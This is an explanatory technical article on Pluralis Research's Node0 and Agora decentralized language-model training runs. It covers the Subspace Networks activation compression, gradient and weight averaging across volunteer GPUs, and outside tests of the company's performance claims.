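# Pluralis Research's Node0: training a language model across volunteers' GPUs over the internet

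## The bandwidth problem and the compression method of June 2025

In September 2025, Pluralis Research, a small AI company, ran Node0, a public experiment in training a large language model over the ordinary internet. Volunteers supplied the graphics processors (GPUs), mostly consumer cards, and each machine held only a slice of a 7.5-billion-parameter model. According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, the run processed 36.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Few researchers had expected a model split this way to train at a usable speed, because the slices have to exchange large amounts of data at every step and home connections are slow. A compression method that Pluralis published in June 2025 made the run possible.

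### Two ways to share the work

Pretraining is the first and most compute-heavy phase of making a language model. In a forward pass, the model predicts each next token in text from a large collection. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change each of the model's weights (its parameters) to reduce the error. An optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the weights slightly, so that the right token becomes more likely next time.

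Large models need many GPUs, which can be used together in two main ways. In data parallelism, several machines hold copies of the same weights, process different text and combine their results through an all-reduce, an exchange that leaves every machine with the group's average. Pipeline parallelism splits the model itself. A transformer, the standard design for language models, is a stack of layers, so one machine can hold the first few and pass its output to the machine with the next few. Each group of consecutive layers is a stage. The numbers that one layer passes to the next are activations, and activation gradients travel the other way. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a set of training slides, suggests as a rule of thumb using data parallelism if the model fits on one GPU and pipeline parallelism if it is too deep to fit.

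Volunteer projects had mostly chosen data parallelism, because its traffic is easier to cut. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) puts a single uncompressed gradient exchange over a home uplink at tens of minutes for a model with billions of parameters. But the machines can synchronize less often and compress what they send. In DiLoCo, each copy of the model trains alone for many steps before synchronizing, and *ResBM* (Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues, 2026) credits methods of this family with reducing synchronization traffic by a factor of up to 500. Compression errors do limited damage in data parallelism, since each copy computes its gradients independently and the errors can average out.

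These data-parallel methods require each accelerator to hold a complete copy of the model, as Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026) point out in *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*. The weights of a 7.5-billion-parameter model take 30 GB in 32-bit numbers. The gradients and the two running averages that the usual optimizer, AdamW, keeps for every weight bring the total to 120 GB, before counting activations. A good gaming card has 24 or 32 GB, so a data-parallel volunteer run must either keep its model small or recruit people who own server hardware.

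### Pluralis and its predecessors

Alexander Long, a computer scientist who had spent more than three years at Amazon, founded Pluralis in December 2023 to try the other way of dividing the work. He argued for this approach in two 2024 essays on Pluralis's blog, *Decentralized Training Looms* in July and *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* in October. Weiss reported in *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI* (2025) that the company had raised that amount in pre-seed and seed funding, led by the venture firms CoinFund and Union Square Ventures. Pluralis had no product yet, and Long told Fortune that he had raised the round on the strength of the team.

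On the day of that announcement, Long published another post on Pluralis's blog, *A Third Path*, which called low-bandwidth model parallelism an "extremely non-consensus position". He wrote that all but one of the researchers he talked to at the start had disagreed with him, and that someone senior at a frontier lab had told a friend the idea would break "training physics". This is a founder's own account, and he had an interest that day in appearing to be a lone believer, but the published results on compressing activations did give people good reason for doubt. Long also had an economic motive for splitting the model, because the participants might own it collectively if none of them ever holds all the weights.

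Before Pluralis's work, Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) had shown in *SWARM Parallelism* that pipelines can run on cheap machines that disconnect without warning. Their system forms temporary, randomized pipelines and rebalances them when a machine fails. They used it to train a transformer with 1 billion shared parameters (about 13 billion if each layer had its own) on T4 GPUs, a modest server card, with less than 200 Mbit/s of network bandwidth. This routing does not reduce the amount of data sent between machines, so they had to add compression separately.

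The other foundation was Hivemind, an open-source library for training across unreliable machines. It supplied a distributed hash table that lets machines find one another without a central directory, a peer-to-peer all-reduce, and a framework for placing different layers on different machines. Snewin writes in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that the company could not have built its own library without Hivemind.

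### What one activation costs to send

Snewin also gives the example of a 32-layer model with 7.5 billion parameters processing a single sequence of 4,096 tokens. Between layers, the model represents each token as 4,096 numbers (the model's width) of 4 bytes each, so each layer's output is 67 MB, or 537 Mbit. (Snewin's post has 563 in one place and 566 in another, both apparently misprints.) A 100 Mbit/s connection takes about 5.4 seconds to send that output. If the outputs of all 32 layers have to be sent, the transfers take nearly 3 minutes for one forward pass and as long again for the backward pass. A 100 Gbit/s datacenter link would carry the same 32 transfers in under a fifth of a second.

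Snewin estimates that an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, would need only 0.04 to 0.07 seconds to compute the batch in this example, so it would be idle for about a hundred times as long as it computes. Without compression, training on all 36.6 billion tokens of Node0's text in sequences of this length would keep one 100 Mbit/s link busy for about three years, counting traffic in both directions across just one boundary between stages. Compressing the activations a hundredfold would cut that to eleven days and a single transfer to about 0.05 seconds, roughly as long as the computation takes.

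Ryabinin and colleagues observed that arithmetic grows faster than network traffic as layers get wider, which they call the square-cube law. Larger models therefore spend a smaller share of training time waiting for the network, but at 7 or 8 billion parameters the effect is still far too small to solve the bandwidth problem.

Ordinary compression does not close the gap either. Storing activations as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers only halves the volume. More aggressive methods distort the numbers, and in a pipeline each stage passes its distorted output to the next, so there are no independent copies whose errors could cancel out. Pluralis derived a theoretical bound for the backward pass. If each layer adds an error of size e and can multiply the errors it receives by 1.1, the accumulated error can reach about 11e in an 8-layer model and about 200e in a 32-layer one. This is the worst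 case, and real networks may do better. Still, Pluralis's *Beyond Top-K* describes an earlier attempt, a more structured way of choosing which numbers to send, that the company moved on from within weeks.

### How Subspace Networks work

In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) instead changed the model so that its activations can be compressed without loss.

The method rests on a feature of every transformer. A layer does not replace the activations it receives; it adds something to them. Let Xₗ be the activations entering layer l, with one row per token and d columns (d being the width). A layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step, and each ends by multiplying an internal result by a weight matrix, its output projection. With A and H for the two internal results and P and Q for the two output projections, and leaving out normalization:

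Xₗ₊₁ = Xₗ + AₗPₗ + HₗQₗ

Following this back to the first layer gives a plain sum:

Xₗ₊₁ = PE + TE + (A₁P₁ + H₁Q₁) + … + (AₗPₗ + HₗQₗ)

The model starts from PE, which encodes each token's position, and TE, which is the token's entry in a lookup table of embeddings.

Each row of AₗPₗ is a weighted sum of the rows of Pₗ, whatever Aₗ contains. Ramasinghe and colleagues constrain the rows of all the output projections to one shared subspace with only k dimensions, so everything the layers add also lies in that subspace. They describe the subspace by a matrix U with d rows and k columns, where the columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. For any row x in the subspace, xUUᵀ = x, where Uᵀ is the transpose of U. The sender multiplies by U and transmits k numbers per token, and the receiver multiplies by Uᵀ to recover all d numbers. With d = 4,096 and k = 40, this reduces the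 traffic about a hundredfold.

The embeddings need separate treatment, because they do not fit in so small a subspace, and forcing them into it made the model worse. Ramasinghe and colleagues therefore split the embedding table into two parts. One part, T_fixed, never changes during training, and every machine stores a copy. The other part is trainable and stays inside the subspace. The sender subtracts whatever the receiver can look up for itself and transmits

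Z = (X − PE − T_fixed)U

and the receiver, which needs only the identity of each token to find the right rows of the table, rebuilds

X = ZUᵀ + PE + T_fixed

In a 2-billion-parameter model the extra tables cost about 400 MB of memory per GPU.

Gradients travel back in the same way. The machine sends GU instead of the full activation gradient G, and the previous stage computes GUUᵀ. This usually differs from G, although the paper states that they are equal, because the projection drops any part of G outside the subspace. The missing part makes no difference to the constrained model, because Pᵀ and Qᵀ cancel anything outside the subspace as the gradient passes through them to the earlier weights, and the output projections themselves can only move within the subspace.

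AdamW scales each weight's update separately, which would gradually tilt the rows of Q out of the subspace, so Ramasinghe and colleagues use one scale per row. For P, they project the weights back into the subspace after each step, which takes about 1% as long as a forward pass. They also let the subspace change during training. U starts out random. Over about 500 steps, the system accumulates the part of the gradient at the last compressed layer that falls outside the subspace. It then adjusts U slightly to capture more of that part and sends the new U to every machine.

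The paper calls this method lossless, but the compression is exact only for vectors in the subspace. For example, let d = 4 and k = 1, and let U be the single column (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2). The vector (3, 3, 3, 3) lies in the subspace. Multiplying it by U gives 6, and multiplying 6 by Uᵀ gives (3, 3, 3, 3) again. The vector (3, 3, 3, 5) lies outside the subspace, so it becomes 7 and comes back as (3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5). A Subspace Network avoids this error because its layers cannot add a vector like (3, 3, 3, 5), but that restriction may exclude vectors the model needs.

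Ramasinghe and colleagues cite rank collapse as a reason to think a model can work in so few dimensions. As an ordinary 2-billion-parameter model trains, its output projections use fewer and fewer independent directions, and the published weights of the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Phi models show the same pattern. This suggests that a model may not need its full width, but it doesn't show that all the layers can share the same 40 dimensions. Janson and colleagues measured the activations of a small unconstrained model of width 1,024, after subtracting the embeddings, and needed about 250 dimensions to capture 99% of their energy (the sum of their squares). That is about a quarter of the width, while Pluralis allows 1%. Experiments are needed to show whether a model can learn to work within that limit.

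### The June 2025 experiments

Most of the paper's tests use a Llama-style model with 2 billion parameters and 8 layers, one per GPU, on links artificially slowed to around 80 Mbit/s. After 12 hours of training with compression on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the model had a perplexity of 23.01. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely next tokens, so lower is better. A model trained without compression on 100 Gbit/s links reached 23.08. Training ran at nearly the same speed in both cases, with 592 tokens per second for the compressed run and 603 for the uncompressed one. On the slow links without compression, training ran at 36 tokens per second, and perplexity was still 602 after 12 hours.

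This is convincing evidence about speed but weaker evidence about the quality of the finished model. Twelve hours at 592 tokens per second is only about 26 million tokens, whereas the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 40 billion for a model of this size. A constraint on what a model can express might well not have a noticeable effect so early in training.

The paper's better answer to that worry is a smaller model of 640 million parameters, which the researchers trained on about 12 billion tokens, close to what the rule prescribes. After the same number of steps, the compressed model again did slightly better than the uncompressed one, with a validation perplexity of 12.53 against 12.61 on the web-text collection C4 and 12.67 against 12.79 on BookCorpus. It processed 22,000 tokens per second, compared with 22,500 for the uncompressed model on fast links. On slow links, the uncompressed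 model processed only 871 tokens per second, and the run would have taken more than five months.

In their largest test, Ramasinghe and colleagues used real long-distance links instead of simulation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-style model on 64 L4 GPUs, a low-end datacenter card, in 8 cloud instances across four regions in North America, Europe and Asia. They split the model into 32 single-layer stages and placed consecutive stages in different regions, so every transfer between stages crossed a link of 60 to 350 Mbit/s. For comparison, they ran the same model within a single region at 16 to 27 Gbit/s. With compression, the model spread across regions matched the single-region one in speed and in loss over time, but without compression it was 13 times slower.

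This 8B model is separate from Node0's 7.5B model and from Pluralis-8B, which the company trained in 2026. It was trained under easier conditions than either, on identical GPUs that the researchers had rented rather than on volunteers' hardware that might disappear at any moment. The paper reports the model's loss curves and throughput but no scores on downstream tasks.

The 8-layer model failed to converge with any of three standard compression techniques (sending only the largest values, using low-rank approximations and reducing numerical precision) when the researchers pushed them toward a hundredfold reduction. Doubling the depth from 8 to 16 layers opened no gap between the compressed and uncompressed models, as expected if the method transmits data exactly. *Subspace Networks* later appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

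### Tests outside Pluralis

Snewin mentions a successful replication outside the company at 1 billion parameters. Other groups published less favorable results in 2026. Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*, combined an adapted version of the method with infrequent data-parallel synchronization. Janson and colleagues used the method as a baseline for their own, in which each stage learns its own subspace. The table gives the final loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. An increase of 0.1 corresponds to about 10% higher perplexity.

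| Test | Model size | Compression | Loss without compression | Loss with Subspace Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeidi and colleagues | 512M | 8× | 2.73 | 2.84 |
| Obeidi and colleagues | 512M | 96× | 2.73 | 2.96 |
| Obeidi and colleagues | 1B | 8× | 2.747 | 2.910 |
| Janson and colleagues | 150M | 4× | 3.13 | 3.39 |
| Janson and colleagues | 1B | 8× | 2.68 | 3.05 |

The last row shows a large gap at a compression far milder than Pluralis's hundredfold. Aboudib and colleagues work at Macrocosmos, which has its own decentralized training network. They wrote their own implementation of Pluralis's method because Pluralis had not released one. At 2 billion parameters and 100-fold compression, their rival design outperformed that implementation.

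Some of this probably reflects how the groups ran the comparison. Janson and colleagues reused the uncompressed model's learning rates without tuning them for compression, and both they and Aboudib and colleagues were presenting competing methods. The choice of optimizer seems to matter more. Pluralis compared its models with ones trained with AdamW, whereas the uncompressed models of Janson and colleagues used Muon, a newer optimizer. According to Aboudib and colleagues, Muon spreads a model's activations over more dimensions, which leaves less redundancy for compression to remove. When Obeidi and colleagues tried the method with plain AdamW and synchronization at every step, which is closer to Pluralis's setup, 8-fold compression raised the loss by only 2.2%, from 2.75 to 2.81.

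So the abstract's claim of "no convergence degradation" looks too strong as a general statement. The constraint does degrade convergence, by an amount that depends on the optimizer, the tuning and the degree of compression. It may still be worthwhile. When Obeidi and colleagues trained their 512M model on 20% more text at 8-fold compression, its loss fell from 2.84 to 2.78, closing about half the gap to 2.73. On a home connection, 20% more training is a modest increase compared with a run that would take 13 times as long without compression.

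## The Node0 run of September 2025

Before Node0, Pluralis had tested Subspace Networks only on rented GPUs. Node0 used them on machines that Pluralis did not control. The fastest volunteers' cards were several times faster than the slowest, some connections were as slow as 80 Mbit/s, and anyone could leave in the middle of a step. Much of the engineering Snewin describes deals with machines that drop out. Pluralis had fewer than ten people at the time, according to a Pluralis post from that autumn.

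### How a batch moved through the model

Node0 used two main kinds of machine. A worker had a GPU and held one copy of one stage. A trainer held no weights, and its job was to send batches of text through the stages and carry the results from one worker to the next. One batch took this path:

1. The trainer picked a worker in the first stage and sent it the batch. The worker ran its layers and returned the activations in compressed form.
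2. The trainer passed those activations to a worker in the second stage, and so on until a worker in the last stage computed the loss.
3. Activation gradients then travelled back through the stages in reverse order. Each worker along the way computed the gradient for its own weights and added it to those from earlier batches.
4. Once the workers of a stage had together processed a target number of samples, they averaged their gradients and each updated its own weights.

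The trainers favored fast workers, since an RTX 3090 computes about five times as fast as a T4, and judged speed by how long a batch took to come back. Ryabinin and colleagues' SWARM system had put newly arrived workers at the front of the queue so that trainers could measure their speed quickly. In Node0, slow machines kept joining and leaving, and this rule gave them priority each time they arrived, which left the fast machines underused. Pluralis moved newcomers to the back of the queue, and throughput recovered.

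Hivemind's distributed hash table also became a bottleneck as the run grew. Pluralis gave each stage its own table so that machines no longer had to handle messages about the other stages.

### Averaging gradients with PowerSGD

Compressing activations does not reduce the traffic in step 4. The gradient of a single layer in this model is about 800 MB, which takes 64 seconds to send over a 100 Mbit/s connection. Pluralis used PowerSGD to compress it 64-fold to 12.5 MB, which takes one second to send.

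PowerSGD approximates a gradient matrix G, with m rows and n columns, by the product of two thin matrices:

G ≈ PQᵀ

P has m rows and Q has n rows, but both have only r columns, so the machines share (m + n)r numbers instead of mn. For a square matrix of width 4,096, r = 32 means sharing 64 times fewer numbers. To find P and Q, each machine computes GQ using the Q from the previous step. The machines average their results and turn the columns into unit vectors at right angles to one another, which gives P. Each machine then computes GᵀP, and they average these results to get the new Q. Every machine can then rebuild the same PQᵀ. The method suits an all-reduce because averaging the products GQ gives the same answer as averaging the full gradients and then multiplying by Q.

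Unlike the compression between stages, this compression loses information. Avraham and colleagues explain that each machine therefore stores what the compression has dropped so far in a memory E. The machine adds E to the next gradient before compressing it, and whatever the compression drops this time becomes the new E. A direction that PowerSGD drops at one step can then get through later.

With Hivemind's version of this memory, a machine updated E even when an all-reduce failed, as if its peers had received the compressed gradient. Pluralis added a backup copy of E, which a machine restored unless the exchanges of both P and Q succeeded.

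PowerSGD made each exchange small, but the workers still had to wait for an exchange before every update, because a gradient is useful only for the step that produced it. Avraham and colleagues write that this waiting became Node0's main bottleneck. Pluralis dropped gradient averaging for its 2026 run.

### What happened when a machine dropped out

Hivemind's original averaging method, Moshpit SGD, needed several rounds of exchange and assumed groups of perhaps 50 to 100 machines. Node0's stages had far fewer machines, and the method often failed to form a group. Pluralis replaced it with a butterfly all-reduce, which finishes in one round and continues with the remaining machines if some drop out.

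Suppose a stage has three workers, A, B and C. In a butterfly all-reduce, each worker collects a different third of the gradient from the others, averages it and sends the result back. If B disconnects partway through, A and C still get averages for their own two thirds, but nobody averages B's third, so A and C each use the gradient they computed themselves for those weights. If A's value for some weight is 0.2 and C's is 0.6, they update that weight differently, and their copies of the stage no longer match. Snewin adds a fourth worker, D, that arrives too late for the averaging and takes a step on its own, starting from weights that are already out of date.

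Exchanges between machines often failed during the run, and in some cases a machine averaged with only 10% of its peers. Repeating each failed exchange until it worked would have kept the copies identical, but failures were so frequent that Pluralis chose to continue training and let the copies drift apart.

Pluralis fixed this with SPARTA, a method that averages a small fraction of the weights themselves at intervals. Node0 did this after every five gradient steps. Snewin does not give the fraction. At 5%, the example that Avraham and colleagues use, a typical weight would be averaged about once in 100 steps. Averaging weights corrects accumulated errors that averaging gradients cannot, because two copies that have moved apart stay apart even if they receive identical gradients from then on. To save bandwidth, Pluralis did not exchange the optimizer's running averages, reasoning that they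 change slowly and tolerate some divergence.

Newcomers were another source of drift. A machine joining mid-run had to download 2.4 GB per layer from an existing worker, made up of 800 MB of weights and 1.6 GB for the optimizer's two running averages. This takes more than three minutes per layer at 100 Mbit/s, and training continued during the download. Workers shared their state only during the first 10% of each round (the interval between two updates), so that downloads would not compete with the all-reduce. A newcomer could start with weights up to five rounds old and rely on SPARTA to align them with the other workers' weights. If it fell further behind, it had to restart the download. Workers that failed two all-reduces in a row had to leave.

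Saving the model was awkward because the stages counted their steps independently, so the whole model was never at, say, step 10,000 at once. Pluralis saved each stage by clock time, which captured the combination of weights that had produced a given loss. The system could also roll back to an earlier save, though the team never needed to during the run.

### Changes to keep training stable

Training occasionally produces a huge gradient that can undo earlier progress. The usual protection is clipping, in which the optimizer scales down the whole gradient if its length exceeds a limit, often 1. Measuring that length requires numbers from every stage, so the stages would have had to exchange data one more time at every step. Pluralis first tried ZClip, which adapts the limit to recent gradients, but its running average took a long time to readjust after a blow-up.

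The team chose a fixed limit of 1/√S for each stage, where S is the number of stages. With 16 stages, the limit would be 0.25. If every stage reached it, the combined length would be √(16 × 0.25²) = 1, the same as under ordinary clipping. The last stage had a limit five times as high. In test runs on centralized hardware, these limits did not affect convergence.

When Pluralis added Subspace Networks to a Llama-style model, it also found that the loss recovered slowly after sudden spikes. Snewin does not know whether the subspace constraint caused this, since Meta's own Llama runs had spikes too. Pluralis solved the problem with two features of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. One is QK-norm, which normalizes the vectors that the attention step compares to keep the attention scores from growing too large. The other moves each layer's normalization from the input of the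 attention and feed-forward steps to their output.

But moving the normalization broke the exact compression. RMSNorm, the normalization used, divides a vector by the typical size of its components, then multiplies each component by its own learned scale. In the earlier four-dimensional example, the subspace contains only vectors with four equal components. RMSNorm's division turns (3, 3, 3, 3) into (1, 1, 1, 1), which is still in the subspace. Learned scales of 1, 1, 1 and 2 then produce (1, 1, 1, 2), which is outside it, so the receiver can no longer rebuild the vector exactly.

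Pluralis fixed this by freezing all the scales at one constant value. RMSNorm then multiplies the whole vector by a single factor, which keeps the vector in the subspace. Snewin says that this makes the operation linear, but that is not quite right, because the factor still depends on the vector. Freezing the scales made little or no difference to convergence in the team's centralized tests.

### Results

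Node0 trained its OLMo-style model for more than three weeks on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational content. The loss fell to 2.75, a perplexity of about 16. Snewin counts 303 active participants and more than 1,700 GPUs, and says many participants had less than 100 Mbit/s of bandwidth. Seventy-eight of the participants each contributed more than one exaFLOP, which is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (the post has "exoFLOP", presumably a misprint).

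Pluralis did not give a total for the run's compute, but a standard rule provides a good estimate. For each token, a model needs about two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass:

6 × 7.5 billion parameters × 36.6 billion tokens ≈ 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

Node0 processed about 5 tokens per parameter, a quarter of the roughly 20 recommended by the usual rule of thumb. The run was a test of the system and stopped well before the model was fully trained.

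The run was also slow. It processed 36.6 billion tokens in more than three weeks, an average of at most about 20,000 tokens per second. Three H100 datacenter GPUs could match that pace, according to the benchmark that Avraham and colleagues use for a Llama model of similar size. The useful work was equivalent to about 25 consumer RTX 3090s running at their full rated speed. Most of the 1,700 GPUs must therefore have been connected only briefly, or spent most of their time waiting, or both. Snewin does not say how many were connected at once.

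Of the 303 participants, 225 each contributed at most one exaFLOP, which is about eight hours of work for an RTX 3090 at full speed. Together they supplied at most 225 exaFLOP, or 14% of the estimated total. The other 78 participants and any machines that Pluralis ran itself supplied the remaining 86% or more.

### What Pluralis left out

Snewin does not say how much of the compute Pluralis supplied, so it is hard to judge how far the run depended on volunteers. The public instructions covered only GPU workers, so the company presumably ran the trainers, but its share of the workers could be anything from negligible to dominant. The volunteers may not all have used machines at home. *Pluralis Node0-7.5B*, a setup guide from the GPU rental company Spheron, told customers how to join from a rented machine and included the A100 and H100, both datacenter cards, in its hardware list.

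The exact dates are missing as well. Pluralis lists the run under September 2025, without a first or last day.

A more serious gap is that Snewin writes that the loss tracked "a centralized baseline" but does not describe the baseline's architecture, data or hardware. If the baseline was also a Subspace Network, the match is evidence that dropouts and drifting copies did little harm, but it does not show how much the subspace constraint itself reduced quality. If the baseline was an ordinary transformer, the result would be considerably more impressive, but hard to reconcile with the losses that other groups later measured. Snewin reports no benchmark scores and does not mention a release of the model's weights, so outsiders can judge the model only by its loss curve. The code is public under a permissive license.

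In its *node0* repository, Pluralis made a bolder claim than Snewin, writing that it could achieve training speed and performance "on par with centralized systems" using the same amount of compute. Pluralis published no figure for the total capacity of the connected GPUs, so nobody can check this directly. The claim is probably wrong about speed, because in 2026 Avraham and colleagues measured the successor system at 63% of the efficiency of a centralized cluster, even after several improvements to its throughput.

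### Who could join and what Pluralis checked

Pluralis described Node0 as permissionless, meaning anyone who met the technical requirements could join without personal approval. A volunteer needed an Nvidia GPU with at least 16 GB of memory, 32 GB of ordinary RAM, 80 GB of disk space and a network port that other machines could reach. Splitting the model kept the GPU requirement low, because one layer's weights, gradients and optimizer state take about 3.2 GB, compared with 120 GB for the whole model.

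Participants still had to pass through the Authorizer, a central service that Pluralis ran. They identified themselves with a token from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and received temporary access. The Authorizer also checked that the node software was unmodified, and anyone who had edited the code got an error message advising them to revert the changes.

Snewin calls this "a weak form of verification", which seems fair, because approved software on a machine does not prove that the numbers it sends came from running that software. A participant who got around the check could send random gradients, which take much less computation to produce than real ones, and still collect credit on the public dashboard. A more hostile participant could send gradients designed to damage the model. The other workers in the stage would average these with their own, because the system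 did not recompute any worker's results. Clipping limits how far one bad update can move the weights, but it doesn't correct the direction. For later versions, Snewin suggests optimization methods that tolerate some dishonest participants and checks on the work of each stage as possible remedies. There is no report of an attack on Node0, although with so little verification a subtle one might have gone unnoticed.

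### The claim to be first

Pluralis called Node0 "the first pretraining run open to the public that can use commodity hardware", which is false if taken literally. In 2021, volunteers used Hivemind to train sahajBERT, a Bengali language model, on their own GPUs and free cloud ones. Later that year, a NeurIPS demonstration invited the public to help train a text-to-image model. Both models were far smaller than Node0's, and every participant's machine had to work with the whole model.

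That difference is the better basis for a claim. Pluralis' *A Third Path*, published in March 2025, described all decentralized training efforts at the time as data-parallel. Ryabinin and colleagues had already run pipelines on unreliable machines, but in a research experiment rather than a public run.

The closest rival is IOTA, which the company Macrocosmos presented in July 2025, about two months before Node0. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that, like Node0, splits one model into groups of layers and gives them to whoever signs up, including owners of consumer GPUs. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in tokens. IOTA pays them to train one model together, whereas an earlier Bittensor project rewarded people for training entire models on their own. Most of that project's reward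 went to the winner, which gave participants a reason to hoard good models.

IOTA relies more openly on a central coordinator than Node0 did. An orchestrator assigns each participant (a "miner") to a layer and decides when miners should merge their weights. It waits until enough of them have completed a minimum number of batches and ignores the rest. To catch false gradients, validators secretly pick a miner, rerun part of its work and compare the results. The miner earns a fixed reward for each backward pass it completes. Checking requires extra computation, and validators have to accept approximate matches because machines doing the same work correctly can produce slightly different numbers.

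Quinque and colleagues were the first to publish the design of an open, pipeline-parallel training network, IOTA, but they called their results preliminary and subject to validation in the production release. Node0 has a good claim to be the first public run to train a multi-billion-parameter model split this way on tens of billions of tokens.

Pluralis could refuse a machine, but it published its requirements in advance and did not choose participants individually. Whether this made Node0 "public" is open to dispute. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) write in *Covenant-72B* that earlier globally distributed models had "only been trained with whitelisted participants", and they present their own 72-billion-parameter run as open and permissionless. Their description of earlier models fits Node0 poorly, and they had a competing claim to promote.

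## The larger runs of 2026 and what they show about the approach

After Node0, Pluralis rebuilt its software to remove the wait for a gradient exchange before every update. It used the new system, Agora, to train two larger models in public in 2026: Pluralis-8B in May and June, and Pluralis-13B in September.

### Averaging weights in the background

In Agora, each worker updates its copy of a stage using only the gradients it computed itself. The copies therefore drift apart, and the workers realign them by averaging weights instead of gradients. Avraham and colleagues explain that gradients change sharply from one step to the next, while weights change only slightly. A weight average is still almost right when it arrives a few steps late, so the workers can keep training while they wait for it.

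Every 20 steps, the workers in a stage average 5% of their weights, a different 5% each time, so each weight is averaged once every 400 steps. Node0 had used SPARTA as a repair on top of gradient averaging, but in Agora an asynchronous version replaces gradient averaging. This averaging needs little bandwidth. A middle stage of Pluralis-8B has about 907 million trainable weights, according to Pluralis' *Memory & Communication*, so each worker sends about 181 MB per round. That takes about seven seconds at 200 Mbit/s, and at the run's usual speed, rounds were about 16 minutes apart.

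A late average creates a problem of its own, because the worker has gone on learning in the meantime. Suppose a worker submits a weight of 0.50 and the group's average is 0.46. By the time the average arrives, as many as five steps later, the worker's own training has moved the weight to 0.53. Replacing 0.53 with 0.46 would throw that progress away. Agora instead adds the difference between the average and the submitted value:

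new weight = 0.53 + (0.46 − 0.50) = 0.49

Drift also affects the backward pass. To save memory, a worker discards its intermediate results after a forward pass and recomputes them when the activation gradient comes back. If all copies of a stage are identical, any worker in the stage can do this. In Agora the copies differ slightly, so a different worker would compute gradients for an output it had not produced. Trainers therefore return each batch to the worker that handled it in the forward pass, and choose another only if that worker has gone. When Avraham and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with batches returned to any worker in the stage, its loss after 8,000 steps was about 0.4 nats higher, which means its perplexity was roughly 50% higher.

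The last big change is to Subspace Networks. The original version pushed each output projection back into the shared subspace after every step. Agora instead writes the projection as W = ZUᵀ and trains only Z, which has k columns instead of d, so W cannot leave the subspace. In the 1B tests, this removed the gradient spikes that the original version showed from the start of training and made the middle stages about 35% smaller. It also makes the size of Pluralis-8B ambiguous, because the model has 8.6 billion trainable parameters but an ordinary transformer of the same dimensions would have about 12 billion.

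### The Pluralis-8B run

Pluralis-8B, which has 32 layers split into seven stages, trained on FineWeb-Edu from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Avraham and colleagues and the Pluralis homepage both give the total as 500 billion tokens, but the company's list of past runs gives 531.8 billion. The lower figure fits the reported 60,000 steps of about 8.4 million tokens each. The run used a measured 3.08 × 10²² FLOP, about 19 times the estimate for Node0. At 58 tokens per parameter, it was a full-length training run rather than a short demonstration.

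The final loss was 2.41, a perplexity of about 11. The loss would probably have been lower if Pluralis had planned for a run of this length. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was scheduled to decline over 154,900 steps, enough for one pass through the dataset's 1.3 trillion tokens. When the run ended at step 60,000, the rate was probably still around 63% of its peak, and models usually improve noticeably as it falls the rest of the way.

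Throughput settled at about 170,000 tokens per second, more than eight times Node0's average. To compare this with a datacenter, Avraham and colleagues divided throughput by the total rated speed of the connected GPUs. Agora processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations of rated capacity. The figure on the public dashboard is 6.74 for a Llama model on eight H100s, so Agora was about 63% as efficient as the centralized setup. Its roughly one hundred GPUs matched the throughput of about 26 H100s.

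Bandwidth no longer limited the contributors, since a connection faster than the required 200 Mbit/s did not help a machine complete more batches. Latency (the delay before a message arrives) mattered more. The contributors closest to Pluralis's machines averaged 98 batches a minute and the most distant 58, although part of that gap comes from the nearby machines having better GPUs. The bandwidth result is the strongest evidence so far that Subspace Networks solve the problem they were designed for, at least on connections considerably better than many of Node0's.

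The run also coped well with departures. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times. When a large group left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly, then recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. To test how many failures training could tolerate, Avraham and colleagues injected failures into a run of a 1B-parameter model. Learning slowed markedly while fewer than about 85% of the expected workers completed each averaging round, and sped up again once the faulty workers had gone. The 85% figure is a rough guide, since it comes from one experiment on a small model. Pluralis settled on having each worker shut itself down after failing two of any three consecutive rounds.

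### What the reference run can and cannot test

Avraham and colleagues compare Pluralis-8B with a reference run on a dedicated cluster of identical machines. The reference run had a slightly lower loss, and the two loss curves stayed close. But the reference run used the same Subspace Network design and SPARTA averaging as Pluralis-8B, and it stopped at 27,000 steps, less than half the length of the public run.

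The comparison is a good test of decentralized execution. It shows that mixed hardware, failed exchanges and constant turnover did little harm over the first 27,000 steps. It cannot show how much the compression hurts performance, because both models use it. Avraham and colleagues say they aim to show that Agora "matches standard centralized training", but that would require a comparison with an ordinary transformer trained on the same data. Their 1B experiments don't settle the matter either. The compressed models matched a centralized reference for about 10,000 steps, but it is unclear from the description whether that reference was also compressed.

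This gap matters because outside groups had measured a penalty at much milder compression. Pluralis-8B was trained with AdamW, the optimizer that showed the smallest penalty in those measurements. Muon seemed to make compression harder, but Pluralis has since reported that models trained with it still develop the low-rank weights the method needs. Pluralis has also proposed a variant, NuMuon, that makes those weights easier to compress. Neither result measures how hundredfold compression affected an 8B model.

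The technical report contains no benchmark scores, which would have allowed comparison with other models. Pluralis designed the dashboard to show accuracy on standard benchmarks during training, but in an early snapshot from May that panel showed "No data yet".

### How open the run was

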